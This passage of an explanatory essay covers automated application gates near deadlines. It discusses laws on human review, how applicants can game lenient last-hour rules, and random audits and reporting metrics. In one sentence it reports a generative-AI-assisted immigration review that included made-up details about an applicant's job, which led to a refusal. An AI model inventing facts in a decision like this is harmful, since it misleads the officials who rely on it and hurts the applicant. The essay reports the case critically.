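There is little evidence that the software biases officers. Moayyed herself has seen risk labels in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. But hiding the software's analysis may not be enough to prevent bias, because an officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that the software didn't approve the application. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applications are bad, and the software approves 500, including 10 of the bad ones. The other 500 go to an officer, and 190 of them are bad, which is 38% compared with 20% of all applications. The officer would be right to think that these applications are worse on average, but suspicion of the whole group would also fall on 310 applicants who have done nothing wrong.

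Software can also influence a refusal that a person signs. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) bans officers from using generative AI to decide applications. Yet according to New Canadian Media, the Toronto Star reported that the department had refused a woman permanent residence after a review assisted by generative AI included made-up details about her job.

California has applied the same one-sided principle to health insurance. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny or modify a treatment request as not medically necessary. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, according to a California Senate page from the bill's author. There is still no good evidence on whether it has reduced wrongful denials. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews suggest that a doctor's signature alone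 would not prevent them.

Under SB 1120, AI tools may not "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*. It is less clear whether an insurer breaks this rule if its software approves easy requests at once and leaves the rest in a long queue for a doctor.

A one-sided gate, where only a person may refuse, still needs a default for applications that nobody reviews in time. If no reviewer is free before a call closes at 5pm, a pending application lapses without anyone refusing it, and the operator can still truthfully report that its software has never rejected an applicant.

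### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score. An organisation therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve what the software recommends.

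The UK relaxed its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now use software alone for most significant decisions, provided they inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or help to examine visa applications. Its high-risk list does not include research grants. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and override them, and organisations that use them must assign competent staff to oversee them. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products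 such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

None of these three laws requires the human review to happen before the applicant's deadline. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request under Article 22. If a gate rejects an application an hour before a call closes, a reply four weeks later can meet that limit but come too late for the applicant.

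## Would people exploit leniency near a deadline, and how would anyone know whether the rule works?

A gate that accepts doubtful submissions in the last hour protects honest applicants whose cases nobody can review in time, but it also gives dishonest applicants a reason to wait. If a submission is 60% likely to be bad, the gate in the invented case rejects it a month before closing but accepts it at 4pm, an hour before closing. Anyone who works this out will submit at 4pm, so the share of bad submissions will rise just when the gate is most lenient.

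### Why waiting would pay

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this behaviour as a game with two moves. A "jury" publishes its rule for accepting or rejecting people. A "contestant" can then change their submission, and does so if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. In one example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well and starts admitting pupils on that basis. Parents respond by buying books nobody reads, and the number of books no longer predicts how well a child will do.

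Submitting later has almost no downside apart from the risk of missing the deadline, so even a slightly more lenient last hour could attract every bad applicant who would otherwise be rejected.

Suppose 110 submissions all look 60% likely to be bad. The gate rejects the 100 that arrive a month early and accepts the 10 that arrive in the last hour, of which six are bad and four are good. The table shows what happens to the last-hour group if some of the 60 bad early applicants wait until then, using the same losses as before (10 for a false acceptance and 40 for a false rejection in the last hour).

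| Bad applicants who wait | Share of last-hour submissions that are bad | Loss from accepting them all | Loss from rejecting them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60 | 160 |
| 5 | 73% | 110 | 160 |
| 10 | 80% | 160 | 160 |
| 60 | 94% | 660 | 160 |

If all 60 wait and the gate still uses an estimate that 60% are bad, it accepts everyone and does 500 units more harm than a strict gate would. If the operator keeps the estimate up to date, the gate stops accepting late submissions once more than 80% are bad. Its loss then never exceeds 160, the same as if it had rejected every late submission from the start. Gaming can therefore eliminate the benefit of leniency, but leniency is worse than strictness only until the operator notices. The four honest latecomers are still rejected because of what other people did.

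Keeping the late threshold secret would help only for a while. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from outcomes. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) found that hiding a fixed rule can work better than using a partly random one while applicants act alone, but loses this advantage once they pool a few observations. Randomness does not depend on secrecy, so a funder could use it to choose which late submissions to check. This is easier to defend than accepting or rejecting people at random.

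Seeing little gaming in the first year would not prove that the rule is safe. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a school's decisions this year change how hard it is for future applicants to adapt to its criteria, by an amount the school can't know in advance. Similarly, a lenient last hour might create a market for advisers who know exactly when to submit, and gaming would then become easier each year.

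### Evidence of false urgency

There is little direct evidence on whether bad submissions cluster before deadlines. A late rush would not by itself be evidence of abuse, since honest people also leave things until the last minute. Evidence is better that criminals fake urgency to get faster and more lenient treatment.

In an emergency, police can ask a technology company for a user's data without waiting for a warrant. These emergency data requests skip the usual court review and rely on trust between companies and governments, according to Biometric Update's *FBI issues warning about fake emergency data requests used to acquire PII*. Criminals have exploited this by breaking into officials' email accounts to send fake requests. The FBI warned companies about the practice in *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), after seeing more discussion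 of it on criminal forums. TechRadar's *FBI warns hackers are filing fake police data requests* reports that the FBI advised companies to be wary of requests that stress urgency and to check the details for inconsistencies.

The warning shows that people will exploit a lenient route if the reward is large enough, though it doesn't show how common the fraud is. This route was especially vulnerable because the person making the request also supplied the evidence that it was urgent, and because a company could not take the data back once it had sent them. A funder with a fixed closing time can avoid both problems.

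### Making it less profitable to wait

The gate should take the deadline from its own records wherever it can. A funder knows that its call closes at 5pm, so nobody can gain by inventing an earlier deadline. A law firm has only the caller's word for the date the caller lost their job, and a bank has only the customer's word that a house purchase completes today, unless it asks the solicitor. Using recorded deadlines prevents false claims of urgency, but people can still wait until a real deadline is close.

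Limiting leniency to acceptances that staff can revoke partly solves the remaining problem. If easy revocation cuts the harm from a false acceptance from 10 to 2, accepting all 70 submissions in the last row of the table causes a total harm of 132, compared with 160 for rejecting them. Leniency is then still less harmful even if every bad applicant waits until near the deadline, provided somebody actually reviews the 70 afterwards.

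*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) offers another reason to add a later check after the gate. In its model, a person passes tests to move up a series of levels, and can either improve their real ability or game the test, which takes less effort. Under some rules, completely unqualified people reach very high levels. But if the tests get harder in small enough steps, a person can do better in the long run by never gaming, because real ability partly carries over to the next test while gaming has to be repeated for each one. An applicant who passed a gate only because of good timing would likewise gain nothing from that timing at a panel review.

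The operator should also estimate p separately for late submissions, which limits the loss to 160 in the table. This takes data, and a funder with 20 late cases per call will quickly notice a jump from 60% to 94% but could easily miss one from 60% to 73%. The method also judges each late applicant partly by how other late applicants behaved, so the operator should combine it with evidence about the individual application.

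Finally, the operator can keep reviewers free for the last hours. If reviewers err 10% of the time and reach all 70 cases, the expected loss is 117, including 0.5 for each review. But at six minutes a case, reviewing them all in the last hour would take seven reviewers, whereas the original ten submissions needed only one. A smaller team can check a random selection, but this deters people only if those caught lose more than the submission itself, for instance because the funder excludes them from the next call.

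### Which attacks remain?

A gate that accepts deferred cases on timeout can be flooded. In Huang and colleagues' model, a person isn't promoted when the classifier abstains, but stays at the same level. But at this kind of gate, an attacker can send hundreds of borderline submissions at 4pm, knowing that reviewers will never reach most of them. An up-to-date p limits how many the gate accepts, but honest applicants still lose their chance of a review. Limiting each verified applicant to one submission makes flooding harder, if the verification happens before the final day.

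Attackers can also behave well for several calls, until the operator's records make late submissions look safe, and then send many bad ones at once. Some acceptances can be revoked without undoing the harm, as when a platform removes a fraudulent advertisement after people have paid.

Defences against gaming can hurt honest people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which fully qualified people, whom the classifier could identify as qualified, have to make an extra effort because others might cheat. If a funder asks late applicants for more proof of identity, an honest person with 20 minutes left may not be able to find it.

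### Is leniency unfair to early applicants?

Two applicants with the same score can get different answers because only one was organised enough to apply early. The usual defence is that the early applicant still has time for a correction. In the invented case, reviewers catch 97.5% of the false rejections made a month before the deadline, so nearly all the good early applicants get in, after some worry and delay.

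That defence fails if nobody reads the early rejections, because those mistakes are then just as permanent as the ones made at 4pm. The gate should therefore reassess every unreviewed rejection shortly before closing, using the same threshold it applies to new arrivals. That way, applying early is not a disadvantage. Bad applicants also have less reason to wait, because all they gain is avoiding the chance that a person reads their submission.

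A competition with a fixed number of awards is harder to make fair, because a late applicant who passes the gate may take an award from someone who applied early. Having the same panel judge both is easier to justify than giving either an award by default. Applicants also aren't always to blame for being late, as with the Californians whose identity documents lay unopened in the office.

### What a gate doesn't learn about the people it rejects

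All these defences require the operator to know how many submissions are bad. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains why this is hard, using the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, which makes it harder to tell whether a predictive model would do better than the judge.

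D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the more general point that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve. A funder that wants to try a threshold of 0.80 in the last hour can't test it on old records if its previous gate rejected everything above 0.50. The new rule would treat submissions between 0.50 and 0.80 differently, but the funder never found out whether those submissions were good.

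Insurers typically investigate the claims that look most suspicious, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) finds that this can teach them the wrong characteristics of fraud. It recommends some exploration, such as picking claims at random with a probability proportional to their predicted risk. Simulations suggest that this method learns the right pattern over time, though there is no proof yet. A funder that checked only late submissions for gaming would make the same mistake as the insurers, because it would miss any abuse among earlier submissions.

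### Why appeals mislead and random audits help

Suppose a gate rejects 100,000 submissions. Applicants appeal 3,000 of the rejections and win half of the appeals, which reveals 1,500 errors. As with YouTube's removals, neither the share of rejections overturned (1.5%) nor the share of appeals won (50%) is a sound estimate of the gate's error rate.

Now suppose auditors reread 1,000 rejections chosen at random and find 40 wrong. That is 4%, which implies about 4,000 errors in all. The usual 95% margin is

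1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points either way, so the true number is probably between about 2,800 and 5,200. Appeals would then have found somewhere between 29% and 54% of the errors.

The margin of error covers only random variation in sampling, not mistakes by the auditors. If they wrongly mark even 1% of the correct rejections as mistakes, the sample will show about ten errors too many. A second auditor should therefore check every apparent mistake without knowing what the first one decided.

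Health insurance provides a real comparison. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of the treatment requests that private Medicare plans had refused, and the insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of those refusals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Successful appeals covered about 6% of all refusals. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), estimates that 13% of refusals met Medicare's coverage rules, based on a random sample of 250 from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers. The figures aren't exactly comparable, since some appeals succeed only because the doctor adds a missing document. But 13% is about twice the share reversed on appeal and far below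 the 80% that someone would estimate by treating appealed refusals as typical.

The US Department of Labor audits refusals of unemployment benefits every year. According to O'Rourke's *Workers Denied* (2025), it takes a random sample of each state's weekly refusals, with at least 150 cases a year for each of three types of refusal. Investigators reread the file and conduct new interviews, so they can find mistakes that don't appear in the file. Over ten years, between 9% and 19% of refusals were improper.

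Samples of this size are large enough to identify a badly run office but not to detect small changes. In a template from the U.S. Department of Labor, an imaginary state with 128 completed cases of one type has an improper refusal rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points.

Last-hour rejections need their own sample. If they make up 2,000 of the 100,000 rejections, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 20 of them. Two errors among those 20 would be consistent with a true error rate from about 1% to 32%. The auditors could instead read 500 last-hour rejections and 500 others. If they found 50 errors in the late group and 20 in the other, they would estimate 200 errors among all late rejections and 3,920 among the rest, or 4,120 in total. They would have to scale up each group separately, because applying the pooled error rate of 7% to all 100,000 rejections would give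 7,000.

Auditors also need to separate wrong decisions from other errors. The US food-benefit programme, SNAP, checks cases in which a state has refused, stopped or suspended a household's benefits. In the 2023 fiscal year, 44.5% of these cases had an error, but only 17% of the decisions were inaccurate, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. Many of the other errors concerned notices and procedures. These still matter near a deadline, because 7% of the notices were never sent, and a household that hears nothing can't correct a mistake. In 2024, the combined error rate ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

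Auditors who read the sample while the call is still open can reinstate the applicants they find were wrongly rejected, and they should do so instead of just counting them. But this takes reviewers away from the queue. Lykouris and Weng object to setting aside a fixed share of reviewers for labelling cases, because a fixed share can't adapt when submissions surge. A funder could audit early rejections as they occur and last-hour rejections the next morning, if it is willing to reopen the call for anyone the auditors find was wrongly rejected.

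### Releasing a few blocked cases

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between facts that exist but are hidden from the decision-maker and facts that arise only after an acceptance. An auditor can check whether a rejected application contained the required letter, but rereading a rejected loan application won't reveal whether the borrower would have repaid. To learn that, the lender has to accept some applicants it would normally reject.

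A bank could do this with small card payments. Suppose it lets through 500 randomly chosen payments, averaging £30 each, that its software would have blocked, and 75 turn out to be fraudulent. The bank refunds £2,250 and learns that about 15% of such payments are fraudulent, give or take three percentage points. The other 425 payments came from honest customers.

An operator should run such an experiment only if it can bear or fully repair the losses itself. A bank can refund £30, but it shouldn't risk a customer's savings to improve its statistics, and a platform shouldn't leave up a threat against a journalist to learn whether the sender meant it. The bank should also cap the number of releases and keep the selection unpredictable, or fraudsters will try to exploit them. Because the operator releases only low-risk cases, it will learn little about the high-risk ones it still blocks.

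Audit results also go out of date. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a decision-maker who publishes a new model in each round. People respond to the model, and the decision-maker then sees outcomes only for those the model accepts. An audit of last year's call likewise reflects how people responded to last year's rule, so the funder should repeat the audit whenever it changes the threshold.

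### What a deadline-aware gate should report

US health insurers already have to publish how often they refuse urgent and standard requests and how long decisions take. The median for standard requests was about a day in 2025. KFF notes that insurers have to publish only percentages, so one that reports 0% of appeals approved may have rejected every appeal or received none. The required figures also don't show how many refusals were wrong, or whether an answer came before the patient needed the treatment. Three measures would provide this missing information for a gate with deadlines.

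| Measure | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Final false rejections | Wrong rejections that nobody corrected before the applicant's deadline, as a share of all rejections | Random audit, plus the dates of corrections |
| Correction ratio | Time taken to correct a wrong rejection, divided by the time that remained when the gate made it | The gate's records |
| Revoked false acceptances | Bad submissions the gate accepted, and how many of those staff revoked before they did harm | Later reviews, plus a random audit of acceptances |

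In the example with 4,000 errors, suppose 900 of the 1,500 successful appeals were decided before the applicant's deadline. The other 3,100 errors became final, or 3.1% of all rejections. The Department of Labor publishes a similar rate, adjusted to exclude improper refusals that were corrected before auditors drew their sample. But a correction made before the audit may still come after the rent was due, so the gate's rate should exclude only errors corrected before the applicant's deadline.

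Operators should count every submission they haven't accepted by the deadline as a rejection. Otherwise they could improve the first measure by leaving difficult cases undecided.

The correction ratio is the time taken to correct a wrong rejection divided by the time that was left before the deadline, so a ratio below 1 means the correction came in time. A correction that takes five hours has a ratio of 0.007 if the mistake was made 30 days before the deadline, but a ratio of 5 if it was made an hour before, which is too late to help. Operators should report the share of wrong rejections with a ratio below 1, counting those never corrected as failures. An average correction time would hide the late cases among the many early ones.

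The number of false acceptances that staff revoke is of little use without the number they miss. Suppose the gate accepts 2,000 doubtful submissions in the last hour, 1,300 of them turn out to be bad, and staff revoke 1,100 of those in time. Accepting the doubtful submissions was still the better choice, because only 65% of them were bad and the threshold is 80%. The harm that got through came from the 200 bad submissions that staff didn't revoke in time.

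The funder can help detect gaming by comparing early and late submissions before and after it publishes its rule. If the late ones get worse while the early ones get better, bad applicants are probably waiting on purpose. If the late ones get worse and the early ones stay the same, the funder may be attracting more bad submissions, or more people may be rushing.
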